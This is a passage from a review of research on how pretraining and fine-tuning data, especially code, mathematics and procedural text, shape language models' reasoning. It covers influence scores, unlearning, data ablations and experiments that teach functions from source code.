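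The researchers also tested the model's grasp of hints, social blunders and what people really mean. Unlearning documents about social life lowered accuracy by 24 points more than a control did, while unlearning documents about science and technology had almost no effect. Yet the social life documents had only middling influence scores for this ability, and across the 24 topics, influence scores did not predict how much unlearning lowered accuracy.

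Unlearning is an imperfect substitute for retraining without the documents. In their later position paper, Matlin and colleagues point out that unlearning may only suppress an ability, which can then return after training on unrelated facts, and that it can damage neighbouring knowledge. They add on the project's website that the experiment doesn't identify single documents as causes or explain how they shape the model.

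An August 2026 revision of the study adds two other open models with 7 billion parameters, Comma and DCLM-Baseline. Unlearning again had selective effects in both, but the influential groups differed across models and corpora. The Command R findings on particular sources, such as code and StackExchange, may therefore not hold more generally, since they come from two models trained on the same data.

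### Hard mathematics and easy code in fine-tuning

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied EK-FAC to supervised fine-tuning, a stage that the Command R study did not score. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 175,000 short mathematics and programming examples, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 long reasoning traces written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They measured each example's influence on the average log-probability of 100 correct answers in mathematics or code.

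Examples from the same field had the most influence, but mathematics examples also helped with code, and vice versa. The mathematics examples that helped most with code were harder problems and those that used symbols such as x. With the long traces, hard problems in both fields helped most with mathematics, while easy programming tasks helped most with code.

Kou and colleagues then replaced easy mathematics problems in the training mix with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition with 30 problems, doubled from 10% to 20%, or from three correct answers to six. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with about 400 problems, accuracy rose from 33.8% to 35.3%, or about six more correct answers. Both scores rose as predicted, but the gains are too small to confirm the pattern.

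The researchers also scored individual sentences by deleting each one from a trace and recalculating the trace's influence. Passages in which DeepSeek-R1 looked for another approach after reaching the correct answer helped with both mathematics and code, which suggests that apparently redundant exploration can be useful training material. Among individual tokens, logical connecting words had the most influence for mathematics, and symbols that mark a program's structure had the most for code.

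Length may explain part of the results for difficulty and exploration. The gradient of an example is the sum of the gradients of its tokens, so a long solution can have more influence than a short one even if its tokens are no more influential on average. Hard problems usually need longer solutions, and deleting a sentence always shortens the trace. Comparing influence per token would show how much of the pattern remains after accounting for length.

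The study has no factual questions, so it can't test the contrast between facts and procedures. It did find effects across fields, whereas in the Command R study, whether a document helped with one task hardly predicted whether it helped with another. The training data may explain part of this difference. All the DeepSeek-R1 traces have a similar style, so a mathematics trace can teach a model how to set out its reasoning about a program. Ruis and colleagues scored ordinary pretraining documents, most of which contain no such traces.

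### Whether anyone has repeated the Command R study

| Study | Models | Text scored | Method | Facts compared with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Up to 52B | Part of the pretraining data | EK-FAC, single documents | Only in a few examples |
| Ruis and colleagues | Command R 7B and 35B | 5 million pretraining documents | EK-FAC, single documents | Yes; similar reasoning questions share influential documents |
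| Chang and colleagues | Up to 8B | All 365 million pretraining passages | TrackStar, single passages | No; tests cover facts |
| Kou and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning examples | EK-FAC, examples, sentences and tokens | No; reasoning only |
| Matlin and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | 5.68 million pretraining documents | TrackStar, 576 groups | Yes; social reasoning stands apart, not reasoning in general |

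Nobody appears to have repeated the Command R study on open data. The Olmo 3 study comes closest, but it didn't trace written reasoning, compare individual questions or check whether influential documents contained the answers. The evidence for the contrast between facts and procedures, as Ruis and colleagues measured it, therefore still comes from two models from one company whose training data outsiders can't inspect.

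A repeat is much more practical now than in 2024 because HCAI-Lab has released the compressed gradients for the Olmo 3 sample. Other researchers could use them to score arithmetic, slope and factual questions without processing all 5.68 million documents again. They would have to add the missing code and mathematics collections, and compare results with and without the correction that removes what the questions have in common.

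Researchers could also search all the training data for the answers. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds which passages of a model's output appear word for word in its training text. In one example, an Olmo model calculates the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10, and the tool finds the whole step, including the answer 210, in the data used after pretraining. An exact match doesn't prove that the model retrieved the step, but if a repeat of the Command R study scored only pretraining documents, it would miss this match.

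## Pretraining with and without code and mathematics

An ablation tests the effect of training data more directly than attribution does. Researchers train comparable models with and without one kind of data and measure how their abilities differ. Unlike an influence score, the result reflects all of training and the joint effect of documents that can substitute for one another. However, removing a category of text doesn't show which documents in it were useful, or whether they supplied answers or methods.

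### What takes the place of the missing text

Models usually improve when they train on more text, so most ablations keep the total number of tokens fixed and replace the removed text with other text. The result therefore measures the effect of substituting one kind of text for another. Suppose a training set is 20% code and 10% mathematics. If researchers remove the code and scale up the rest in proportion, the share of mathematics rises to 10/80, or 12.5%, so the model without code trains on 25% more mathematics. If it does better on mathematics tests, the code may have been harmful, or the extra mathematics may have helped.

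Researchers can instead add code to a fixed amount of other text. The model with code then trains for longer, so a fair comparison requires a second model trained with the same amount of extra text of another kind. This comparison still substitutes code for other text, but only in the added data, and both models keep all of the original text.

The problem mostly disappears when developers compare mathematics collections with one another. In *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), for instance, each collection in turn made up 30% of the training mix, so one set of mathematics replaced another.

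### The early evidence that code helps

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters. One was an existing model trained on 100 gigabytes of text. They trained the other on a similar 100 gigabytes of text and about 50 gigabytes of Python programs. The model trained with code scored higher on all six of their tests, none of which was a mathematics test. It scored 36.1% versus 32.2% on analogies, 28.7% versus 27.0% on legal examination questions, and 40.9% versus 36.4% on logic. The logic scores correspond to 9 and 8 right answers out of 22, so that gain was apparently a single question.

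The comparison is also flawed because the model with code trained on more tokens, about 42 billion against about 26.5 billion for the model without code. The extra training could therefore explain the gains, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) pointed out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*

In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) at Cohere trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. They measured "reasoning" as the average score on 11 natural-language benchmarks, covering tasks such as question answering and sentence completion. This average was highest with 25% code, at 3.4% above the model without code. It stayed high until the share of code reached 75%, and with 100% code it was 18.3% below the model without code. World knowledge scores fell with each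 increase in code, by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%.

The order of training made a larger difference. Models that trained on code, or on an equal mix of code and text, before a long stage of mostly text scored 8% to 9% higher on reasoning than a text-only model with the same total training budget.

All these figures are relative, so if the text-only model scored 50%, a gain of 3.4% would be 1.7 percentage points. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models with 1 billion parameters three times on each of 25 corpora, changing only the random seed. For some corpora, accuracy on most tests varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. An average over 11 benchmarks should vary less, so the benefit of 25% code is small but may well be real.

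Petty and colleagues did test arithmetic, using models with 374 million parameters trained on mixtures of web pages and GitHub code, with five random seeds for each mixture. In one set of experiments, they fixed the total at 132 billion tokens. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of web text and added up to 132 billion tokens of code. Arithmetic improved with more code in both sets, especially for larger numbers, though with a fixed total it peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to decline.

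The arithmetic questions were multiple choice, and choosing an answer is easier than calculating one. One question is 68824 times 42716, and its seven options include "banana" and "house". The last digits, 4 and 6, multiply to 24, so the answer must end in 4, which leaves only two options. A model could therefore improve by learning a few regularities of multiplication.

Code also helped models translate English sentences into logical formulas, but it made them worse at general knowledge and at turning active sentences into passive ones. These losses occurred even when Petty and colleagues added code without removing web text, so a shortage of English can't fully explain them. When the total amount of training data was fixed, code raised the best results across a wide range of multiple-choice tasks and made results more variable, but had no statistically significant effect on the average.

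### Standalone programs

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, separated programs from text that mixes programs with explanation, and reached a much less favourable conclusion about code. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, divided into seven domains: web pages, code, mixed code and natural language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. The code domain contains only standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, without comments or instructions. Notebooks, question-and-answer pages and tutorials are in the mixed domain.

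The researchers trained three mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. One model trained on all seven domains, one on everything except code, and one on everything except mathematics. When a domain was removed, the others were scaled up in proportion to keep the total fixed. The mixed domain stayed in all three datasets. The models were probably trained on only a fraction of the 10-trillion-token corpus, because covering all of it with the published settings (24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences) would require sequences of about 200,000 tokens each.

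The model with standalone code was much better at programming than the model without it, but scored 14.38% lower on average on mathematics benchmarks. Its score was almost the same on the school problems of GSM8K, but 22.64% lower on the competition problems of MATH, 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench and 71.53% lower on Minerva-Math. It also scored about 2% lower on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense.

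These percentages are almost certainly relative changes, although the paper doesn't say so. It gives scores for four smaller models, and none exceeds 19% on Minerva-Math, so none could lose 71 points. In the model with 32 experts, including code lowered the score on 500 MATH problems (MATH500) from 33.6% to 26.4%. That is a drop of 7.2 percentage points, or 21% of the higher score, which is close to the reported 22.64%.

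The table gives the change in points when the training data of these smaller models included code. The last column averages the seven mathematics benchmarks that have scores for all four. The dense models have no separate experts.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | -1.9 | -7.2 | +0.9 | -2.6 |
| 16 experts | -3.3 | -3.0 | +3.4 | -0.9 |
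| Dense, 5 billion parameters | +1.5 | -7.4 | +2.7 | -1.4 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | -2.6 | -2.8 | +3.6 | -1.2 |

These results only partly match the main experiment, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as showing the same pattern. Code lowered the average in every model, but by about 3% to 6% in relative terms, compared with 14.38% in the main experiment. MATH500 scores fell in all four models, by more than 7 points in two of them, which is hard to attribute to chance. But OlympiadBench scores rose in all four, whereas in the main experiment they fell by almost half. The published tables also contain errors. The programming totals for the models with 16 and 32 experts are identical to two decimal places, although the individual scores differ.

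Even the consistent results don't show that programs interfere with mathematics, because the model without code trained on more mathematics. Zhao and colleagues note in an appendix that giving more of a fixed budget to code leaves less for mathematics. To separate the two explanations, researchers could replace the code with web pages alone and keep the amount of mathematics constant.

This may also explain why Petty and colleagues found the opposite for arithmetic. In their experiments, code replaced ordinary web pages, which contain little mathematics, while in Zhao and colleagues' experiments it replaced a mixture that included a large, carefully filtered mathematics collection.

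### What the mathematics data contributed

Removing the mathematics domain reduced accuracy on mathematics far more than removing code did. In the model with 32 experts, accuracy fell from 54.6% to 25.3% on GSM8K and from 26.4% to 7.0% on MATH500. Mathematical documents therefore have a large combined effect, even if each one has little influence, as in the Command R study. Yet the dense model with 5 billion parameters still solved 44% of the GSM8K problems when trained without this domain, so it must have learned much of its school mathematics from other text. Neither result helps decide whether the models recall answers or apply methods they have learned, because the mathematics domain contains worked problems with their answers as well as explanations.

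Mathematics data also affected programming. In the main experiment, it raised competitive programming scores by 37.11% on CodeForces and 11.26% on LiveCodeBench, and lowered the score for predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) by 17.30%, all in relative terms. Zhao and colleagues suggest that competitive programming benefits from the algorithmic and symbolic thinking in mathematical text. Experiments with the smaller models didn't confirm these changes. On CodeForces, mathematics data raised one model's score from 3.9% to 5.6%, lowered another's from 5.9% to 1.2%, and made no difference to the other two. On CRUXEval, it raised the scores of all four.

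### Structured mathematics

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the kind of mathematics but kept the total amount fixed, which avoids most of the substitution problem. They looked for solutions that set out their intermediate steps, which they call cognitive scaffolds. In their example, the task is to find every integer n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution has numbered and titled steps, each using the result of the one before.

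To find such text, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of ordinary prose, then used it to select documents from the mathematics domain that look like code. Replacing part of the other mathematics with these documents raised the average mathematics score by 17.56%. The gains were largest on hard problems, at 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench, but GSM8K scores fell by 6.29%. Programming scores fell by only about 1%.

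This is better evidence for the value of worked procedures than the code ablation is, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The selected documents had 4.4 derivation steps on average, compared with 3.4 in the original mathematics data. They were also more than five times as long, and their indentation ratio was 0.54 instead of almost zero. The gain could come from the additional steps, the layout, or harder and more carefully written problems. Researchers could test this by comparing the selected documents with equally long prose solutions to the same problems.

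Zhao and colleagues also examined which experts the router chose. Removing code greatly changed its choices for programming questions, while removing the structured mathematics caused smaller changes spread over many experts. They take this to mean that structured mathematics improves reasoning without disturbing other abilities. The routing patterns fit that explanation, but they don't show what the experts compute.

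### Different meanings of "code"

Much of the disagreement over code comes from what each study removed from its training data and what it kept. Aryabumi and colleagues removed both GitHub and StackExchange from their text data, so their experiments show what code adds to text with little explained code. Zhao and colleagues kept explained code in every model's training data, so their experiment shows what standalone programs add to data that already includes it. Programs could easily help in one case and not in the other.

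The code files also differed. Petty and colleagues kept the comments in their code and speculated that a program paired with a description of what it does may be especially useful. Zhao and colleagues removed the comments from theirs. In some of Aryabumi and colleagues' experiments, 20% of the code was markup such as Markdown and HTML, which can contain a lot of ordinary prose.

Aryabumi and colleagues made a more direct comparison using models trained only on code. When they replaced 15% of the programs with GitHub issues, StackExchange threads and notebooks, reasoning scores rose by 6.3%, but programming scores fell by 9.4%. Code accompanied by explanations therefore seems to help reasoning more than code alone, though any English might help a model otherwise trained only on programs. Replacing 10% of the programs with synthetic, formally verified Python problems raised reasoning scores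 even more, by 9%, so the quality of the code may matter as much as explanation.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that text mixing code or mathematics with explanation accounts for the gains that earlier studies attributed to code. This is plausible, but they never removed such text from the pretraining data, so their experiments don't measure how much it contributes.

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that code doesn't have to be executable to be useful. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on 120,000 programming answers and on altered versions of them. Disrupting the code's structure did more damage than disrupting its meaning, and pseudocode or flowcharts could work as well as real programs. The effect on mathematics depends on the model. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, fine-tuned six models on 1,706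 programming problems. Mathematics scores rose for four of them, but Gemma 2's score fell by 3.0 points. Neither study can show what code contributes to pretraining, because the models were already pretrained.

### Arithmetic from known sources

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained much smaller models, with 86 million and 152 million parameters, but knew exactly what arithmetic the training data contained. Half of the data was web text and the other half was synthetic arithmetic in four forms, with equal numbers of tokens. The first form is worked examples, which list the result of each step in a fixed notation, such as 34 and 40 for 17 * 2 + 6. The second and third present such calculations in English and as lines of a program. The fourth consists of isolated facts, such as 88 * 2 = 176, whose results are never used in another calculation. The test had 200 problems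 that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training.

The researchers took the larger model when it had just begun to solve these problems and continued training it on data with one form of arithmetic removed. As a control, they removed the same amount of data at random.

| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| English descriptions | 144 |
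| Program traces | 139 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

Worked examples seem indispensable and isolated facts only moderately useful, as the procedural account predicts. But only the worked examples used the test's notation, so a model trained without them might calculate correctly and still fail the test. The models were very sensitive to notation, solving up to 99% of simple problems in familiar notations but at most 2% of the same problems in English. Their method was also narrow, since none solved more than 0.5% of additions or subtractions with three-digit numbers, which were larger than those in training.

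Lee and colleagues also trained an 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, then briefly trained both on the same arithmetic. The model trained first on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, while the other solved 26. Code can't have displaced any mathematics here, so this is the clearest evidence that programs prepare a model to learn arithmetic. The advantage may be specific to this test, though, because its notation, with labels such as "STEP_1" and "MULTIPLY", looks more like a program than a web page.

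### Comparison with the Command R study

StackExchange, the most over-represented source for reasoning in the Command R study, consists largely of pages where people explain programs and formulas. Zhao and colleagues would classify many of these pages as mixed code and text. Both studies therefore suggest that explained code is a more promising source of mathematical ability than standalone programs, even though they used different models, data and methods.

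Neither study removed such pages to test the conclusion. In the Command R study, StackExchange was also prominent among the harmful documents and for the controls. StackExchange's mathematics sites may also offer explanations without code.

Lee and colleagues calculated influence over short stretches of training and confirmed the scores by retraining. Worked examples and isolated facts were each 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of documents as in the data overall, and similarly over-represented among the most harmful 5%. But removing the worked examples did far more damage than removing the facts. A source's high share of influential documents, helpful or harmful, therefore shows that the model is sensitive to that source, but not how much worse the model would perform without it.

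They also found that the influence rankings of individual documents hardly agreed between training runs. When they changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings correlated at between -0.01 and 0.09. These models are tiny, but the result makes it more likely that the correlation of 0.02 between the two Command R models reflects randomness in training rather than their difference in size. The same categories were over-represented from run to run, so the Command R findings about sources such as StackExchange may be more stable than the rankings of single documents.

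To measure what explained code contributes, researchers could replace it with standalone programs during pretraining, hold the amount of mathematics constant, and test the models on written calculations. Aryabumi and colleagues came closest to this experiment, but they replaced programs with explained code only in models trained without ordinary text, and they didn't test arithmetic.

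## Experiments that teach procedures without worked answers

Mathematical text usually combines explanations with worked answers, so removing it from pretraining can't show whether explanations alone would be enough to teach a procedure. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Cook, Sapora and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on the source code of invented functions and then asking what the functions return. For half of the functions in their main experiment, the models saw the code but never a worked example. The work follows up the Command R study's finding that programs for calculating slopes were among its influential documents. Laura Ruis, the first author of that study, also took part in this one.

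### From source code to a test question

One of the functions is called Blaankle:

```
def Blaankle(x):
    t0 = x + x
    t1 = 1 * abs(t0)
    return t1
```

It doubles a number and then removes any minus sign. For an input of -7, t0 is -14 and the result is 14.

Cook and colleagues trained models with two losses. Let c be a short text that identifies the function, such as a request for its code. Let s be the code itself, x an input, and y the solution for that input. Then

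declarative loss = −log p(s | c)

execution loss = −log p(y | c, x)

The declarative loss is low when the model can write out Blaankle's code on request. The execution loss is low when the model gives 14 for -7 from a prompt that contains only the function's name and the input. The solution can be the answer alone or include written steps.

In the main experiment, the researchers used 100 practice functions, each with 30 solved examples, and 100 test functions with no solved examples. They arranged the training in two ways.

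| Curriculum | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Code and solved examples of the practice functions | Code of the test functions |
| Retroactive | Code of all the functions | Solved examples of the practice functions |

Suppose Blaankle is a test function. In the proactive curriculum, the model first learns from the practice functions how code relates to results, then trains on Blaankle's code. In the retroactive curriculum, it trains on Blaankle's code before it has practised running any code, and Blaankle doesn't appear in Stage 2. In both cases, the test is a word problem that requires computing, for example, the Blaankle of -7. The code is not in the prompt, so the model has to rely on what it stored in its parameters.

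The influence formula helps explain why practice on other functions might matter. One small training step on Blaankle's code, with learning rate η, changes the log-probability of the solution by approximately

−η ∇log p(y | c, x)ᵀ ∇(declarative loss)

Apart from the factor η, this is the code's influence on the solution, ignoring curvature. If the two gradients are perpendicular, learning the code hardly changes the answer. Cook and colleagues describe Stage 1 of the proactive curriculum as training the model until the gradient from the code predicts the update that running the code would require. A document's influence therefore depends on what else the model has learned. The slope programs in the Command R study may have had influence only because the models had already learned from other documents how code relates to results.

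### Results on invented functions

Before training, the models scored zero on the invented test functions. After the full proactive curriculum, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B answered 37% of the questions about them correctly. Either stage alone left accuracy low or negligible. The result for Stage 2 alone matters most, because the model trained on the code of the exact functions in the test and still could hardly run them. Besides predicting the text of an instruction, the model needed practice linking other instructions to behaviour.

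It is less clear what the practice taught. Qwen3-14B could already run many such functions when the code was in the prompt, so Stage 1 may mainly have taught it to recall code by name and then follow it. That would be a kind of retrieval, of a method rather than an answer. The models could sometimes give the right result without writing out the steps, though less often than when they did.

After the same Stage 1, Cook and colleagues also taught Qwen3-14B a new function either from one piece of code or from up to 100 solved examples. The code worked about as well as 100 examples or better. But Stage 1 itself used 3,000 solved examples, so if the code saves 100 examples per new function, it takes 30 functions to make up for them.

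Models also learned functions less well from prose descriptions than from code, although the gap was smaller for larger models. In prose, Blaankle is a process that doubles its input and returns the absolute value of the result. Prose can be ambiguous, but the models may also have had more practice at following code. The result fits the suggestion from code ablations that training on code can prepare a model for calculation, but it doesn't show that code would be better for a model with a different training history. Varying the wording of the requests for code was also essential.

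To a limited extent, the models could combine test functions they had learned separately, for instance by applying one to the result of another. OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes did this without writing out the steps, while the smaller models needed to write them out.

For the retroactive curriculum, the researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the practice problems and training reinforces its successful attempts. Reinforcement learning worked much better. With supervised fine-tuning, the model first memorized the practice examples and only later improved on the test functions.

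Even the best training was less reliable than putting the code in the prompt. A model can refer back to code in its prompt at every step, whereas a small error in what it learned in training can spoil the whole calculation.

### Leetcode, ciphers and grammars

The researchers used 500 problems from Leetcode, a website of programming problems, for practice and 100 for testing. The proactive curriculum again gave the highest accuracy, but the retroactive curriculum did no better than training on the practice examples alone. The models also did well even before training, because they had probably seen similar programs in pretraining. These results are therefore much weaker evidence that the models learned procedures from descriptions.

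The ciphers provide a cleaner test because the researchers invented them, as variations on well-known ones. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. On the web, a shift of 13 is far more common than most others. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on Leetcode programs, then on the ciphers' code, on solved examples with a similar imbalance between shifts, or on both. The model trained only on the examples got worse when the shift changed. The model trained only on the code was more consistent, and the one trained on both did best. In ordinary pretraining, a general description could also make up for examples that cover only the common cases, if the model has learned to use descriptions.

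Cook and colleagues also invented 200 grammars, which set rules such as whether the verb comes before the object. They gave the models example sentences for 100 of them and only the rules for the other 100. They checked the models' sentences with a parser, a program that tests whether a sentence follows a grammar. Models trained on only one stage did about as well as a random choice of words, while models trained on both did far better, without any written steps. The retroactive curriculum also worked, though less well. So the effect is not limited to Python, though Python and these grammars are both formal notations with exact rules.

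### Mixed training data

Ordinary pretraining doesn't put practice and descriptions in separate stages. To test whether the order was necessary, Cook and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a single mixture of both. When each test function's code appeared only a few times, the model did worse than with two-stage training, but it did nearly as well when the code appeared more often. The researchers suggest that early encounters with a function's code are wasted because the model hasn't yet learned how code relates to results.

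A pretraining corpus contains many descriptions of each common method, so models could plausibly learn from descriptions during pretraining too. Training on more practice functions also helped. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters needed 800 practice functions to do about as well on the test functions as an 8-billion-parameter model did with 100.

These experiments show that a model can learn a particular procedure from a description alone if it has practised on other procedures. They don't show how often this happens in pretraining. Every model had already finished pretraining, which included a great deal of code, and the practice examples had the same form as the test questions. Pretraining text also contains many worked slope calculations, so a model that can calculate a slope may have learned the method from those rather than from a formula or a program.

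### Reusing a program in another language

A model that learns a method from a JavaScript program has to store it in a form that is useful outside JavaScript. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, October 2026) found that strong coding models store methods in such a form, at least for moving between programming languages.

The researchers gave models prompts that each described a programming task and ended with the same closing instruction. After a model had processed the whole prompt, they blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from the internal state it had built up at the closing instruction. They tested 26 models on 31 tasks in ten languages. The best coding models still solved many of the tasks, so that state must have contained the necessary information.

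They then tested whether this state has separate parts. Their hypothesis is that

Z(f, l, s) ≈ Z₀ + F(f) + L(l) + S(s)

where Z is the state, f is what the program computes, l is the programming language, and s is the strategy, such as repeating a loop or having a function call itself. Z₀ is common to all tasks. If the formula holds, the difference between the state for multiplying a number's digits and the state for adding them is the same in every language, because the other terms cancel.

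To check, the researchers measured this difference in other languages and added it to the state for adding digits in, say, Java, which should make the model write a Java program that multiplies digits. They counted a trial as a success only if the program passed six tests. These edits usually worked nearly as well as edits measured in the same language. The researchers could also use two separate edits to supply the function and the language when the prompt named neither. Controlling function, language and strategy together was much harder. The edits had no such effect on Pythia, an older model with little training on code.

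The evidence is narrow. The edits used four similar digit tasks, which the researchers chose because the models could solve them with the description hidden. The parts also aren't fully separate. When the researchers applied a strategy from Haskell to Java, the model wrote valid Java in a style closer to Haskell.

A model could also succeed by storing a copy of a program it had just read. Gemma-4-31B reproduced an example program exactly in 39 of 40 trials when the example was visible. When the example was hidden, the model never reproduced it exactly but was still correct in 31. The internal state of RWKV-7, which has a different architecture, did contain something close to a copy. When the researchers transplanted that state into a new prompt, the model reproduced the example in 35 of 40 trials.

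In the experiment most relevant to training data, Christensen and colleagues fine-tuned models on an invented algorithm, vantril, in Python only, and the models could then write it in several other languages. Unlike in the task set by Cook and colleagues, the models had to write the algorithm rather than work out its result. The experiment shows that a model can learn something from a document in one notation and use it in another. That makes it more plausible that a JavaScript function could help with a slope calculation in English, but Christensen and colleagues didn't test written calculations.

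They suggest that models learn shared parts because storing them once takes fewer dimensions. Suppose 20 languages can all express the same computation, which takes 10 dimensions to represent, and each language needs 5 more dimensions of its own. Storing the computation separately for each language takes 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions, while storing it once takes 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

Christensen and colleagues built artificial data with this structure, using three functions and eight languages, and trained small transformers on it. Combined edits of function and language succeeded in 99% of trials in a model that could look back only seven tokens at a time, but in only 9% in a model that could look back over the whole text. The second model predicted the data about equally well, but it may have stored the shared part elsewhere or not separated it. Text that expresses the same method in many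 forms can therefore lead to reusable representations, but good prediction doesn't guarantee them. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that large models acquired their reusable representations this way.

### Algorithm-generated data

Another group of experiments uses "procedural data", which are symbol sequences produced by a simple program, such as the balanced brackets ([{}]). These sequences differ from procedural documents, such as a program for calculating slope, because they contain no method for answering any question. Training on them can still teach a network useful operations, such as looking back for an earlier symbol.

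Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained tiny two-layer transformers on such sequences and then on simple tasks. In one task, which tests recall from context, the model reads 30 pairs of markers and values, sees one of the markers again, and must give its value. Models trained only on this task reached 11% accuracy (the abstract rounds this to 10%), while those first trained on balanced brackets of four kinds reached 98%.

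A likely reason is that a closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, so the model must learn to look back and find it. The structure of the sequences was essential. Training on brackets that matched but weren't properly nested gave only 7% accuracy with four kinds of bracket. When the researchers also shuffled the symbols in the best early training data for each task, accuracy on the recall task fell back to about 10%.

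The early training in this experiment lasted up to a million steps, compared with 10,000 steps on the recall task itself. It didn't improve the model's abilities in general. The same four-bracket data reduced accuracy from 83% to 56% on sorting, and from 76% to 36% on addition with the digits reversed. Early training with 16 kinds of bracket raised accuracy on both tasks.

Jiang and colleagues tested a short early stage of training in larger models, with about 124 million parameters. The models trained first on simpler sequence tasks, such as sorting symbols or removing duplicates, and then on web text, code or school-style mathematics problems. About 2 million tokens of the sequence tasks, equal to 0.1% to 0.3% of the later training data, were enough to improve the models' predictions. Models given a short early stage also needed only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics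 to reach the same loss as models trained without one.

For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the early stage reduced perplexity on web text from 28.8 to 27.3 and on code from 3.45 to 3.36. Scores on question-answering tests changed much less. For example, accuracy on an easy science test rose from 37.3% to 38.2%.

Much of this advantage may disappear with longer training. The 1.3-billion-parameter models in *Procedural Pretraining* trained on at most 10.5 billion tokens. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, August 2026) trained 254-million-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of web text, some of them after first training on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data. It measured their average accuracy on 17 tasks involving word forms, reading and other language skills.

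| Early training data | Final perplexity | Average accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Removing duplicates, sorting and merging symbols | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

Final perplexity differs by less than 1% across the models, but the logical derivations clearly raised accuracy. In these, the model is given premises such as "P implies Q" and "P" and has to write the next step, "Q". The derivations have no subject matter, but they are closer to procedural documents than brackets are because they apply explicit rules in steps. The size of the gain may partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only those on which at least one model reached 80%, which could favour a model that was unusually good at a few tasks.

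### Where the benefit lies in the network

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, looked for the parts of the network responsible for the benefit of pretraining on procedural data. They trained small transformers on algorithm-generated data, kept the parameters of only some layers and reset the rest to random values. They then trained the whole network on a new task.

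The useful parameters were often in the attention layers. For models first trained to copy sequences, keeping all the parameters gave an accuracy of 18.8% on the recall task, while keeping only the attention layers gave 99.0%. The other layers had apparently learned something specific to copying that interfered with recall. For addition with reversed digits, however, keeping the feed-forward layers or the whole network worked better.

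The most striking result for brackets doesn't follow this pattern either. Jiang and colleagues report 98% accuracy on recall with the whole bracket-trained network, but only 12% with its attention layers alone and 9% with its feed-forward layers alone. In their larger models, the attention layers were more useful for pure code, the feed-forward layers for ordinary language, and both helped with a mixture of text and code.

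The Command R scores leave out the attention layers. If documents full of nested brackets or repeated symbols help with arithmetic through those layers, the scores would not show it.

These experiments show that a model can acquire a general operation from data that contain no facts and no relevant answers. Code and tables are structured similarly and might have the same effect in ordinary pretraining, but none of these studies tested that. The studies also provide little evidence on whether a model learns to calculate a slope from pages that explain how, because a network that can look up an earlier symbol still has to learn which numbers to subtract.

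### Facts and methods in the prompt

A model may fail at a problem because it lacks a fact or because it lacks a way to approach the problem. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, April 2026) compared these two possibilities by giving models extra text at the time of answering. For each problem, GPT-5.2 wrote a factual paragraph with definitions, formulas or theorems, and a procedural paragraph with a general strategy and ways to check the work. Its instructions were designed to keep the answer and any intermediate results out of both paragraphs.

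The researchers tested three ordinary chat models and three reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models had been further trained to write long reasoning traces. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over the same models when given no paragraph, calculated from the published results for each model. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Test | Chat models, facts | Chat models, methods | Reasoning models, facts | Reasoning models, methods |
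|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 18.5 | 20.6 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.8 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

Procedural paragraphs helped more on average than factual ones for all six models, but factual paragraphs did better in 4 of the 18 individual comparisons. The differences were small compared with the gains from having either kind of paragraph. On AIME's 30 problems, procedural paragraphs did better by an average of 1.7 points across the six models, and a single model accounted for more than half of that advantage.

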